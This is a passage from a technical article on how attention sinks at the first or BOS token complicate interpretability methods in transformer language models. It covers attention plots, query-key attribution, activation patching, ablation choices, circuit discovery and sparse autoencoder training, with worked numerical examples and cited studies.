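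A single average can therefore mislabel a working induction head, even on an input that reveals its function. Suppose such a head gives the BOS token 0.95 of its attention throughout the first copy and 0.10 throughout the second. Its average sink weight is about 0.53, well above the usual threshold of 0.3. Averaging only over later queries, the correction for early positions described earlier, gives 0.10 and removes the sink label. Neither average shows that the head is idle in the first copy and active in the second, so the analyst needs separate values for queries with and without a match.

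*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) found the same behaviour in a more complex circuit. The researchers gave models examples such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, then asked for 3+3. A model that has inferred that it should add 1 to the sum answers 7. To find the heads responsible in Gemma-2 9B, they used path patching, a form of activation patching that sends the replaced activation only along chosen routes to later components. The replacement activations came from a run with ordinary addition examples.

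They identified three groups of heads:

- Eight previous-token heads attend from each example's answer to the equals sign before it, and register that the answer is unexpected.
- Six function-induction heads attend from the last equals sign to the earlier answers, and write the instruction to add one.
- Four consolidation heads in the last two layers attend mainly to the current token and the BOS token.

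Replacing the outputs of the six function-induction heads with their outputs from ordinary addition reduced accuracy on the altered task from 86% to 0%, and the model went back to giving correct sums. Replacing six random heads had little effect. The altered task therefore depends on the function-induction heads, yet many heads in the circuit attend to the BOS token across much of the prompt. Ye and colleagues report that this mostly happens at positions that are not causally relevant to the task. For the function-induction heads, the important row of the attention pattern is the one for the last equals sign. An average over all rows would mostly reflect positions where the head has no effect on the task.

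The consolidation heads are different because they attend to the BOS token even at the position where the model produces its answer. If a head divides its attention between only the BOS token and the current token, renormalizing without the BOS token gives the current token a weight of 1 in every row. The plot would never change, and it would hide how the head divides its attention, which is the only thing that can vary in its attention pattern. The role of these heads remains unclear, but their combined output favours the ordinary sum and so opposes the function-induction heads.

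In the Llama-2 7B circuit, one function-induction head and one previous-token head attend heavily to the first occurrence of a token that recurs in every example. Ye and colleagues suggest that this may be an approximate no-op. If so, the token is a delimiter sink, and a plot that hides only the first column would make the attention to it look like part of the task.

### Query-key attribution

Attention patterns show where a head attends, and patching shows at which positions this matters, but neither explains why a particular key received a high score. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) introduces query-key attribution to explain these scores, because attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed and so leave them unexplained.

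The method starts from a dictionary trained on the residual stream. The dictionary writes the vector at position *i* as a sum of learned features, a constant bias and an error:

$$x_i = \sum_m z_m(i)\,d_m + \mu + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $z_m(i)$ is the strength of feature *m* at position *i*, $d_m$ is its direction, $\mu$ is the bias, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. Leaving aside scaling, normalization and the head's own biases, the attention score is

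$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$$

This expression is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in the query-side vector when the key-side vector is fixed, and the reverse. Substituting the sum for both vectors therefore splits the score exactly into terms, one for each pair of a query-side component and a key-side component. The term for query feature *m* and key feature *n* is

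$$z_m(i)\,z_n(j)\;d_m^\top W_{QK}\,d_n$$

The bias and the error on each side produce similar terms. With 50 active features at each position, each side has 52 components, and pairing them gives 2,704 terms. The analyst sorts them by size and reads the largest.

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a text has mentioned Aunt Sally and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The attribution showed that the responsible heads attend partly to names in general and partly to names of aunts and uncles. The researchers then removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from the keys at "Sally", in 3 to 10% of the model's heads, without changing what those heads would copy. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the terms identified by the method affect the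 model's behaviour.

Another of their examples shows why idle heads matter even when the analyst studies scores. When the model is asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two match, and another set does so if they don't, so the information lies in whether each head attends to "banana" at all. Changing a "yellow" feature to "red" on the query side reduced attention in the first set, increased it in the second, and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The attention that leaves "banana" must go to other positions, most likely the sink, although the experiment did not track it.

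### A fixed direction for the sink score

Query-key attribution becomes simpler when the key belongs to a BOS token. As shown earlier, the key $k_s$ of a fixed BOS token is the same in every prompt. With the query bias included, the sink score is

$$s_{is} = (W_Q x_i + b_Q)\cdot k_s = x_i\cdot r + b_Q\cdot k_s, \qquad r = W_Q^\top k_s$$

For a given head, $b_Q\cdot k_s$ is constant and $r$ is a fixed direction in the residual stream, so the prompt can change the sink score only by changing the query's component along $r$. Query feature $m$ adds $z_m(i)\,(d_m\cdot r)$, and the sign of this product determines whether the feature raises or lowers the score. This leaves about 50 terms to read instead of 2,704.

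An analyst can compute *r* once and compare it with every feature in the dictionary before running any prompts. The calculation uses the model's actual key, so the dictionary does not have to reproduce the unusual vector at the sink position. In GPT-2, the constant term includes $\Delta_1$, the query bias's contribution, which strongly favours the first position.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) used the same linearity to explain scores for ordinary keys. Their prompts for Llama 3.1-8B Instruct listed objects in labelled boxes and asked which box held one of them. They split the query into a part for the object's place in the list, a part for its identity, and a remainder. The scores from the three parts added up to the total, so the remainder's score was the amount that place and identity didn't explain. The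 same split works for the sink, with $k_s$ replacing the box label's key.

Normalization complicates this result. Most models rescale $x_i$ before computing the query. If the rescaling divides by a number $\rho_i$, and *r* absorbs the learned scaling factors, the first term becomes $x_i\cdot r/\rho_i$. For example, if $x_i\cdot r$ is 12 for two queries but $\rho_i$ is 2 for one and 3 for the other, the term is 6 for the first and 4 for the second. Kamath and colleagues replace the normalization with a linear approximation around the prompt being studied. The resulting terms describe that prompt, but they do not predict exactly what removing a feature would do, because that would also change $\rho_i$.

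Rotary encoding makes the direction depend on distance, because only the difference between the query's and the key's rotation affects the score:

$$s_{is} = q_i\cdot R_{s-i}\,k_s, \qquad r_{i-s} = W_Q^\top R_{s-i}\,k_s$$

A head in a Llama model therefore has one fixed direction for each distance from the sink. These directions may be similar in practice, since Kiya and colleagues found that changing the rotary angle of the first token's key had little effect on the sinks. But they counted heads with sinks and did not compare individual scores. An analyst can compute the direction at a few distances and check how much it changes.

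The key at a delimiter sink, or at a first position without a BOS token, can vary with the text, so *r* has to come from the prompt under study.

### From a score to a weight

Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete explanation of an attention score does not explain the attention weight, because positions compete in the softmax. Explaining why a head attended to one position may require explaining why it did not attend to the others. Their method provides scores for all positions, including negative contributions, but the analyst still has to search by hand for the ones that matter.

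In the example with 100 keys, the sink's score was the same with the weak and the strong match, so a list of its terms could not explain why its weight fell. Rearranging the earlier formula for the gate $1-a$ separates the two influences, where *Z* is again the sum of the exponentials of the other scores:

$$\log\frac{a}{1-a} = s_{is} - \log Z$$

The stronger match raised $\log Z$ from 4.77 to 8.03, which accounts for the whole fall in sink weight. To explain a change in sink weight between two prompts, an analyst should first compute how much the sink score and $\log Z$ each changed. If most of the change is in $\log Z$, attributing the sink score will explain little.

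For a comparison between the sink and a single token, the softmax denominator cancels. Leaving out the scaling factor again,

$$\log\frac{a_{ij}}{a_{is}} = s_{ij} - s_{is} = q_i\cdot(k_j - k_s)$$

With the strong match, the difference is 8 − 6 = 2, so the match receives $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the weight of the sink. In a model with rotary encoding, both keys must include their rotations. The difference is still linear in the query, so the analyst can attribute it to query features in the same way as a single score.

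Attributing the difference between two scores also removes terms that have no effect on the attention pattern. For example, a query feature that adds 3 to every key's score would appear as a large positive contribution to the sink score, but it contributes zero to the difference.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present an interactive tool that combines attention plots with query-key attribution over a broad range of text. They note that a head could attend to one kind of token if it is present and to another otherwise, by giving the first kind higher scores. A head that falls back on a sink fits this description. But they had so far studied only one query and one key at a time, so they would miss any logic that relies on competition between keys. They do not discuss the first token or the BOS token separately.

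By default, the HeadVis tool colours each token by the largest attention weight it gives to any key. If the sink is among those keys, a token where the head is idle can look as important as one where it is active. Another view selects pairs of tokens by the length of the vector that the head writes from one to the other, as Kobayashi and colleagues proposed. This measure gives less prominence to a sink with a short value vector.

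The opposite error is to mistake useful attention to an uninformative token for a sink. Luger and colleagues studied two heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku where this could happen. One attends from a newline to the previous newline to help compute the width of the line. The other responds to a country that does not fit its surroundings. In a text about Zambia, it gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", where an earlier head had written features for Zambia. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. A reader would not have guessed this from the token "a", but the query-key attribution directly identified the two countries.

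## Patching and ablation around the sink

Attention patterns and scores show where a head attends, but an analyst has to intervene to learn whether that attention affects the output. Standard interventions produce very different results at the sink. Activation patching at a fixed BOS token shows an effect of exactly zero, whatever the token's role in the model, while some ablations at the same position leave the model unable to predict text.

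### Why patching gives the sink an effect of zero

Activation patching uses a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour under study, and a corrupted prompt. Analysts replace an activation *z* in the clean run with its value $z^*$ from the corrupted run and measure the change in a metric *M*, usually the difference between the model's final scores for a right and a wrong answer.

If both prompts start with the same BOS token, the causal mask makes that token's residual stream, keys and values identical in the two runs. Patching any of them replaces an activation with a copy of itself, so *M* cannot change. This holds in every layer and for every token before the first difference between the prompts. For example, if the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the corrupted one has other names in the same places, patching "When" has no effect. The first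 position therefore has zero effect even without a BOS token.

Running the model once for every patch is slow, so analysts often estimate the effects with a gradient instead:

$$\Delta M \approx (z^* - z)\cdot\nabla_z M$$

At a shared BOS token the first factor is zero, so the estimate is zero however large the gradient is. This method can therefore miss even extreme sensitivity of the model to the sink's value vector.

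If the two prompts start with different tokens, patching the first position can have an effect in the early layers. From the middle layers on, the effect will usually be small, because the vectors at that position are nearly identical whatever the token is. The same applies to a delimiter with massive activations that comes after the point where the prompts first differ. In both cases, a small effect means only that the sink's own activations hardly differ between the prompts, and the model may still need them.

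### Patches that change the sink weight

A sink with a fixed key and value can still affect the comparison through its weight. In the example with 100 keys, suppose the clean prompt contains the strong match and the corrupted prompt contains the weak one. The sink weight is 0.12 in the clean run and 0.77 in the corrupted run, so in the corrupted run the head writes much more of the sink vector *b* and much less of *c*, the average over the other positions. This difference in weight must come from a query or a key at some other position.

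| Patched activation | Can it differ between the runs? | Effect on this head's sink weight |
|---|---|---|
| Key or value at the BOS token | No | None |
| Query at position *i* | Yes | Can change it |
| Key at the matching token | Yes | Can change it |
| Value at the matching token | Yes | None |
| Row of attention weights at *i* | Yes | Replaces it |
| Output of the head at *i* | Yes | None, but brings in the output that the other run's weights produced |

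Patching the head's output is a good first step because it includes every route by which the head could matter. If it has a large effect, patching the query, the keys and the values separately shows which route is responsible. A new query can change all of the scores, including the sink's. A new key at the matching token leaves the sink's score at 6 but still changes its attention weight.

Patching the attention row keeps the clean values and changes only the weights. Copying the corrupted row into the clean run would lower the weight on the match from 0.86 to 0.04 and raise the weight on the sink from 0.12 to 0.77. If this changes the answer while patching the values does not, the effect comes from where the head attends. The row also determines how attention is divided among the ordinary tokens, so attributing the effect to the sink requires changing only the sink weight.

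Many analysts patch the whole residual stream at each position and layer, then plot the effects as a grid. The grid shows zeros at the BOS token and perhaps a large effect at the matching token. Part of that effect can come from attention moving to or from the sink, but all of it appears at the matching token.

### Position-aware circuit discovery

Automatic methods apply the gradient estimate to every connection, or edge, between two components of the model and keep the most important edges as the circuit. They usually add up an edge's scores over all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues show in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) that this can hide important edges, since a score of 100 at one position would cancel a score of −100 at another. They ranked GPT-2 small's edges for completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, once with cancellation and once without.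 The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed in 17.1% of their entries, compared with 3.9% for lists made by the same method from different subsets of the data.

Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores each position separately and adds edges between positions. A head at position *t* has three edges to each position it can attend to: one for the value there, one for the key there, and one for the query at *t*. To score an edge, PEAP recomputes the head's output with the corrupted version of that vector and multiplies the change in output by the gradient. For the query edge, it uses the corrupted query only in the attention score with that position's key and the clean query in all the other attention scores.

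The value and key edges to a shared first token therefore score zero, but the query edge can have a nonzero score. In the strong-match case, suppose the corrupted query raises the sink's attention score from 6 to 9. With the other scores unchanged, the sink weight rises from 0.12 to 0.72 and the match's weight falls from 0.86 to 0.27. PEAP can detect this change even though the sink's key and value are the same in both runs. If the sink weight rises because the matching token's key fits the query less well, PEAP credits that token's key edge instead.

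To compare prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans and add up the scores within each span. They don't treat the first position specially, though in the task with Mary and John the first word is its own span. In their manual division for WinoBias, a test of gender bias in interpreting pronouns, the first span is a phrase such as "The doctor". If the prompt has no BOS token, "The" is probably the sink, so a change in attention to the sink would be counted as a change in attention to the doctor. Giving the first token its own span prevents this.

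The experiments tested circuits from GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B by ablating all edges outside the circuit. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's value of *M* divided by the full model's. Hard faithfulness is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model predict the same token. Position-aware circuits reached high hard faithfulness with far fewer edges than circuits that ignored position, and with orders of magnitude fewer for similar faithfulness on a task where GPT-2 must complete a year with a later one. Automatically generated spans worked about as well as hand-made ones when the language model that created them was also given information about which tokens mattered. On WinoBias, soft faithfulness fell before it rose as circuits grew, because small circuits often favoured the correct answer on prompts where the full model gave the biased one.

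Faithfulness tests can miss the sink for the same reason patching can. If an analyst ablates the edges outside the circuit by replacing their activations with those from the corrupted prompt, the keys and values at a shared first token don't change, so the sink keeps working even if the circuit contains none of its edges. High faithfulness therefore shows that the circuit captures the difference between the prompts, but the behaviour may still depend on a sink outside the circuit.

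### Four ways to ablate a sink

Ablation doesn't need a second prompt, so it can show a dependence on something that never changes. But "ablating the sink" can mean at least four different things:

- Masking the key sets the sink's score to minus infinity, so that it gets no attention.
- Zeroing the value keeps the attention but removes what the head reads from the sink.
- Zeroing the residual stream at the sink removes the source of both its key and its value.
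- Averaging replaces the residual stream at the sink with its mean over a dataset.

The table applies each of them to the weak match. It assumes a fixed BOS token and a model without biases.

| Ablation | Sink weight | Weight on the weak match | What the head writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.77 *b* + 0.23 *c* |
| Mask the key | 0 | 0.17 | *c* |
| Zero the value | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.23 *c* |
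| Zero the residual stream | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.99 *c* |
| Average the residual stream | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.77 *b* + 0.23 *c* |

Masking the key partly switches on an idle head. The head now writes more than four times as much of *c*, mostly from irrelevant tokens. The effect is strongest in the heads that were least active. Masking multiplies the contribution of the other tokens by 100 at a sink weight of 0.99, but by only 1.13 in the strong-match case. A drop in performance after masking may therefore come from unwanted output rather than the loss of anything the sink supplied. The analyst should also leave the first query unmasked, because it has no other key to attend to.

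Zeroing the sink's value vector removes only $a\,b$, the sink weight times the sink vector, and leaves the attention weights on the other tokens unchanged. It is therefore the cleanest test of whether the model uses the sink vector. If the sink vector is negligible, the output should hardly change.

Zeroing the residual stream has less predictable effects. In a model without biases, such as Llama, a vector of zeros produces a key and a value of zero. The first position attends only to itself, so later blocks add nothing there and the vector stays at zero through the rest of the model. The sink's score becomes zero, but this removes the sink only if other tokens score around zero or higher. Subtracting 6 from every score in the example doesn't change the attention weights, but it gives the sink a score of 0, the weak match −3 and the other tokens −6. A key of zero then leaves the sink's score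 at 0 and its weight at 0.77, so the ablation has the same effect as zeroing the value.

This situation is realistic, since *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* reports that in LLaMA2-7B, scores on ordinary keys were often negative, while scores on the tokens with massive activations were slightly positive. An analyst should therefore remeasure the sink weight after zeroing a key or a residual stream vector.

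Replacing a fixed BOS token's vector with its average over prompts changes nothing, because the vector is the same in every prompt. Finding no effect therefore doesn't show whether the model needs the sink. The sink position must also be averaged separately from the others. If one position in a 64-token text has a value of 2,622 in some coordinate and the rest are close to zero, the average over positions is about 41, roughly 200 times a typical value of 0.2. Using that average for an ordinary token would give it a large value in that coordinate, which later layers use to identify a sink.

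### Masking compared with zeroing the value

Masking changes the head's output by $a(c-b)$, while zeroing the value changes it by $-a\,b$, so masking changes the output less only if $c$ is close to $b$. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compares the two ablations in a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions by removing noise step by step. Both ablations started from the same noise. In all 15 starting situations, masking the BOS token changed the final action less than zeroing its value did.

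Masking disturbed the final action less than value zeroing did, but it disturbed each attention block's output more. The change in that output had an average length of 5.67 with masking and 2.96 with value zeroing. These measurements don't support one possible explanation, that masking gives the other tokens more weight and their larger contribution replaces what the BOS token supplied. The averages leave out about half of the queries at layer 1, where attention to the BOS token was highest. Still, the size of a change inside the model evidently doesn't reliably predict its effect on the model's output.

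In *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) zeroed the first token's value in two Qwen3 models, first in every head and then only in heads with an average sink weight above 0.75.

| Model | Heads with the value set to zero | Average over nine benchmarks | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 70.36 | 75.42 | 87.64 |
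| Qwen3-8B | All | 64.10 | 50.27 | 87.57 |
| Qwen3-8B | Sink weight above 0.75 | 70.38 | 75.46 | 87.87 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 66.91 | 79.05 | 82.41 |
| Qwen3-14B | All | 65.90 | 74.67 | 81.73 |
| Qwen3-14B | Sink weight above 0.75 | 67.09 | 79.05 | 81.80 |

The 8B model lost a third of its MMLU score when the first token's value was zeroed in all heads, so Fu and colleagues' description of the loss as negligible fits the 14B model's average but not the 8B model. Their main claim is much better supported by the selective version, in which zeroing the value only in heads with a high sink weight barely affects performance. For those heads, the no-op reading is close to correct. The damage came from heads that attend to the first token less. Some of them may use it as an ordinary token, since Qwen models are not trained with a BOS token and the first position can hold part of the text.

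The 8B model's mathematics score barely changed, while its general knowledge score fell sharply. Removing a sink vector may therefore be safe for one task but not for another, so an analyst should repeat the test on the task under study. The strength of the intervention also matters, since Shi and colleagues report that removing the sink completely always made their models worse, while moderately weakening it improved results.

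### Zeroing and averaging massive activations

Ablating the residual stream at the sink also removes the massive activations, which produce the sink's key in most released models. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that when the first feed-forward block's contribution at the BOS token was removed in LLaMA3 8B, no sink formed in any later layer. The vector at that token stayed about as long as the others, instead of growing to around 1,000 times their length. The interventions on GPT-2's sink circuit likewise removed most of the sink by editing its source. Removing one block's contribution may not be enough in models such as Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, where massive activations develop in more than one stage.

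Sun and colleagues' test of zeroing or averaging the massive activations themselves, described earlier for LLaMA2-13B, gave the same pattern in LLaMA2-7B.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Perplexity on books | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | Infinite | 36.75% |
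| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their averages | 5.47 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their averages | 4.88 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Zeroing at most four values in the 7B model left it no better than chance on these five benchmarks, where guessing would score about 40%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no effect.

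Besides the loss of *b* and the extra weight on *c*, the collapse may also occur because normalization no longer shrinks the rest of the vector. In the earlier example, removing the value of 2,622 makes the other values about 200 times larger after normalization. The first position then gives later heads information about its token that they hardly ever received during training.

Replacing massive activations with their averages is a mild edit because their sizes vary little between texts. The largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and in LLaMA2-13B the spread was only about 1%. The experiment thus removed variation of a few percent and showed that the models work without it. The test did cover some real variation, because the texts started with different tokens. In the 13B model only the first token has massive activations, so their size could not have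 varied otherwise.

The vision encoders with register tokens give stronger evidence that a sink can hold a constant. Sun and colleagues replaced the entire vector at every register, in every layer, with its average over 10,000 images, and image recognition accuracy stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the original in four models of different sizes. Unlike a BOS token under a causal mask, a register can attend to the whole image, so its vector could have varied with the image in ways that mattered.

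### Zero ablation of idle heads

The choice between zero and the average also matters when an analyst ablates a whole head. At a position where the head is idle, it writes mostly $a\,b$. Setting its output to zero deletes this nearly constant vector, which was present throughout training and which later layers may rely on as they would a bias. Performance can then fall even though the head passed on no information about the prompt, and the analyst may wrongly add the head to the circuit.

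Suppose a head's sink weight is 0.95 at nine positions out of ten and 0.10 at the tenth. Its average output then contains (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10) *b* = 0.865 *b*. At an idle position, zero ablation removes 0.95 *b*, while mean ablation changes the amount of *b* by only 0.085, about a tenth as much. At the active position, mean ablation still removes most of the head's output from non-sink tokens. Mean ablation therefore measures the effect of the varying part of the output, which is usually what a circuit should explain.

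Zero ablation overstates a head's importance by an amount that depends on *b*, which is negligible in many heads. Fu and colleagues cite two studies in which zeroing more than a quarter of a model's heads preserved its accuracy. Zeroing the Llama 2 head that responds to code hardly affected predictions on Wikipedia text. Xu also zeroed outputs when ablating former induction heads, but the comparison with random heads from the same layers gives some protection against overstating their importance. An analyst can run both zero and mean ablation on the same head. If zero ablation has a large effect and mean ablation a small one, the model probably depends on the head's constant output.

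The result of mean ablation depends on which data is averaged. If the head is active at every averaged position, the average contains little of *b*, and using it at an idle position removes almost as much of the constant as zeroing would. The averaging data should therefore include ordinary text as well as the task prompts. Mean ablation also cannot show that the constant matters, because it leaves most of the constant in place.

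### Circuits in models with sparse attention

If sinks complicate circuit analysis, a model without them might have simpler circuits. The closest experiment is by Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They continued training GPT-2 and OLMo-7B with a gate on every pair of a query and a key. The gate is either open or closed, and it multiplies the attention weight after the softmax:

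$$o_i = W_O\sum_{j\le i} g_{ij}\,a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad g_{ij}\in\{0,1\}$$

Training minimised the number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss near a fixed target. GPT-2's loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50, although 0.22% of its attention edges stayed open. In a 64-token text, this leaves each head with an average of about five of its 2,080 possible edges, so most heads have no open edges at most positions.

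Attention to the BOS token nearly disappeared as well. In ordinary GPT-2 it rises after the early layers and stays high, but in the sparse model it occurs mainly in the first three layers and is about zero from layer 5 on (layers are numbered from 0).

Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of heads or edges that explained 90% of the model's preference for the correct answer. Across several tasks in the two models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. Sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads to copy a sequence of letters, while the original needed 61. Attribution graphs also became simpler, taking on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions to explain 90% of the influence between two features.

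The training penalised every attention edge, so the sink disappeared together with almost all other connections. Any of those losses could have made the circuits smaller, and removing diffuse attention among ordinary tokens is at least as plausible a cause as removing the sink. The result therefore does not establish that the sink caused the larger circuits in the original models.

The new training also reorganised the model. The most important heads in the sparse and original versions of GPT-2 overlapped by only 40 to 50%. When Draye and colleagues compared the same head in both versions, only 5 to 10% of its edges matched, compared with 2 to 5% for randomly paired heads. The small circuits are therefore partly new, so an analyst cannot use them to infer what the original circuits would look like without a sink.

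The gates may also have replaced the sink's function. Like the output gates described earlier, they let a head write nothing even when it has no sink. Because the gates act after the softmax, the BOS token could still lower the weights of other tokens. If its softmax weight is 0.95 and its gate is closed, the head reads nothing from it, but the other tokens share only 0.05. If Draye and colleagues measured attention after the gates, a value of zero for the BOS token would not rule this out.

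To measure each model's circuit, they froze the components outside it at either zero or their average activation and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. Zeroing idle heads could make the original model's circuits look too large, because the analyst would have to keep heads only for their constant output. Trying the average as well reduces this risk but may not remove it. Training one model with a penalty only on edges to the BOS token, and another with a penalty only on the other edges, would show how much of the simplification comes from the sink.

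## Training dictionaries and building feature graphs

A single head can take part in many unrelated behaviours, so many analysts build circuits from dictionary features instead of heads. They first have to train or download a dictionary. The sink causes problems in training because training minimises squared error, and the first token's very long activation vector can account for much of the total error.

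### What the sink does to the training loss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns a residual stream vector *x* into feature activations *z* and rebuilds the vector from them:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most activations to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a learned constant. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty *S* on active features:

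$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,S(z)$$

Some sparse autoencoders penalise the sum of the activations, and others penalise the number of active features. TopK autoencoders instead keep only the *k* largest activations at each token. BatchTopK autoencoders keep the *kN* largest activations in a batch of *N* tokens, so some tokens can use more features than others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sink's vector has length 3,000 and every other vector has length 100. A gap this large is plausible, since *the curious case of the bos token* finds activations on the BOS token about 100 times as large as at later positions in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2b and Llama 3.2. The sink's squared length is 9,000,000, compared with 10,000 for any other token. In a text of 1,024 tokens, the other 1,023 add up to 10.23 million, so the sink accounts for 47% of the total squared length.

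Now suppose a dictionary reconstructs the sink perfectly but leaves half of the squared length at every other token unexplained.

| Tokens in the text | Sink's share of squared length | Share explained, all tokens | Share explained, sink left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 88% | 94% | 50% |
| 1,024 | 47% | 73% | 50% |
| 2,048 | 31% | 65% | 50% |

The dictionary performs equally poorly on ordinary text in all three rows, but its overall score depends on the length of the text. Researchers usually report the share of variance explained, which they calculate after subtracting the average vector. Subtracting the average hardly helps, because the sink moves the average over 1,024 tokens by only about 3 units.

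The sink also strongly influences what the dictionary learns. The update to a feature's direction is proportional to the feature's activation times the reconstruction error. Early in training, both grow with the vector's length, so a sink vector 30 times as long as an ordinary token's has about 900 times the influence.

A dictionary can easily learn a fixed BOS token, since one feature pointing in the direction of its activation is enough. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, point out that every training prompt includes this activation. They trained on about 300 million tokens in contexts of 256, which implies over a million copies of the same vector. The BOS token is thus an extremely common input, and they found that dictionaries memorise common inputs, reconstructing frequent tokens more accurately than rare ones and with fewer active features.

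Without a BOS token, the sink's vector varies slightly, and the loss overweights this variation. For example, LLaMA2-7B's largest massive activation has a standard deviation of 141, which gives a variance of about 20,000, twice the squared length of an ordinary token in the illustration. The dictionary can therefore reduce the loss more by capturing small changes in the sink than by reconstructing a whole ordinary token, even though the model works just as well when those changes are averaged away.

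### Ways to handle the sink in training

An analyst can keep the sink, drop it, or transform the vectors before training. The table applies each choice to the 1,024-token example, assuming the BOS token is the only sink.

| Treatment | Sink's share of squared length | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every position | 47% | One position dominates the loss |
| Drop the BOS token | 0% | Keeps any delimiter sinks |
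| Drop all special tokens | 0% | Also removes chat markers |
| Drop vectors above a set length | 0% | Needs a cutoff for each layer |
| Rescale every vector to the same length | 0.1% | Discards differences in length |
| Subtract the average vector | 47% | Leaves the sink almost unchanged |

Dropping the BOS token works only if that token is the only sink. In a model trained without a BOS token, the rule should drop the first position, whatever token is there. If the first full stop is also a sink, with the same length of 3,000, it accounts for 47% of the squared length that remains after the BOS token is dropped.

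A cutoff on the length of activation vectors finds both. For example, a cutoff of ten times the layer's median length would remove only the sink in the illustration. The analyst has to compute the cutoff separately for each layer, since not every layer has massive activations. The cutoff misses local sinks, but these have ordinary lengths and so don't distort the loss.

Rescaling each activation vector to the same length makes the sink count as one token among 1,024. It also matches the input to the model's own blocks, which receive normalised vectors. To insert a reconstruction back into the residual stream, the analyst has to multiply it by the original vector's length. Dividing the whole dataset by one constant would leave the sink 30 times as long as the other vectors.

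Dooms and Wilhelm apply a similar correction to the evaluation, dividing each token's squared error by the squared length of its activation vector. In the illustration, averaging these ratios gives a score of 50% explained, however long the text is. They also add a learned vector for each vocabulary token to the reconstruction, so that the features don't have to represent the token itself. For a fixed BOS token, this vector could in principle supply the entire reconstruction, but the encoder would still have to learn not to activate any features there.

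I would use a length cutoff or rescaling for most purposes, but neither is safe until the analyst knows whether the dictionary will later have to run on the sink token's activations.

### Outlier coordinates and outlier positions

Subtracting the average solves the problem of dead features, which is easy to confuse with the sink. Dead features never activate on any input, so they never receive a gradient. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026), almost no features died on GPT-2, but 72% died on the protein model AlphaFold3 with identical settings.

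They trace the difference to coordinates that have a large and nearly constant value at every token. A feature's activation before $\sigma$, with direction *w* and average input $\mu$, splits into two parts:

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot\mu + w\cdot(x-\mu)$$

Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate adds about 10 to a feature's pre-activation, so the feature fires on everything, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10, so the feature never fires.

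Simon and colleagues measure the severity as $\gamma = \|\mu\|/\|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ now stands for the standard deviations of the coordinates. At the start of training, the expected share of features that no input can activate is

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi(-C/\gamma)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and *C* is about 4.26 for 100,000 tokens. The share is practically zero at $\gamma = 1$, about 20% at 5 and 39% at 15, and it approaches 50% as $\gamma$ grows. In a TopK autoencoder, many more features die because the same few win at every token. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ predicted both kinds of death well, with rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89.

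Subtracting the average reduced the initial share of dead features from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to almost zero on the protein model ESM3. Training can also correct the offset through $b_{\text{dec}}$, but 75 to 90% of features were still dead after two million steps when $\gamma$ was high.

A sink has the opposite profile. If one coordinate is 3,000 at the sink and averages zero at the other 1,023 tokens, its mean is 2.9 and its standard deviation is 94, a mean-to-standard-deviation ratio of only 0.03. Subtracting the mean changes the sink's value from 3,000 to 2,997. Simon and colleagues distinguish their outlier coordinates from outliers at individual tokens, and they were able to train dictionaries without dead features on every language model they tested.

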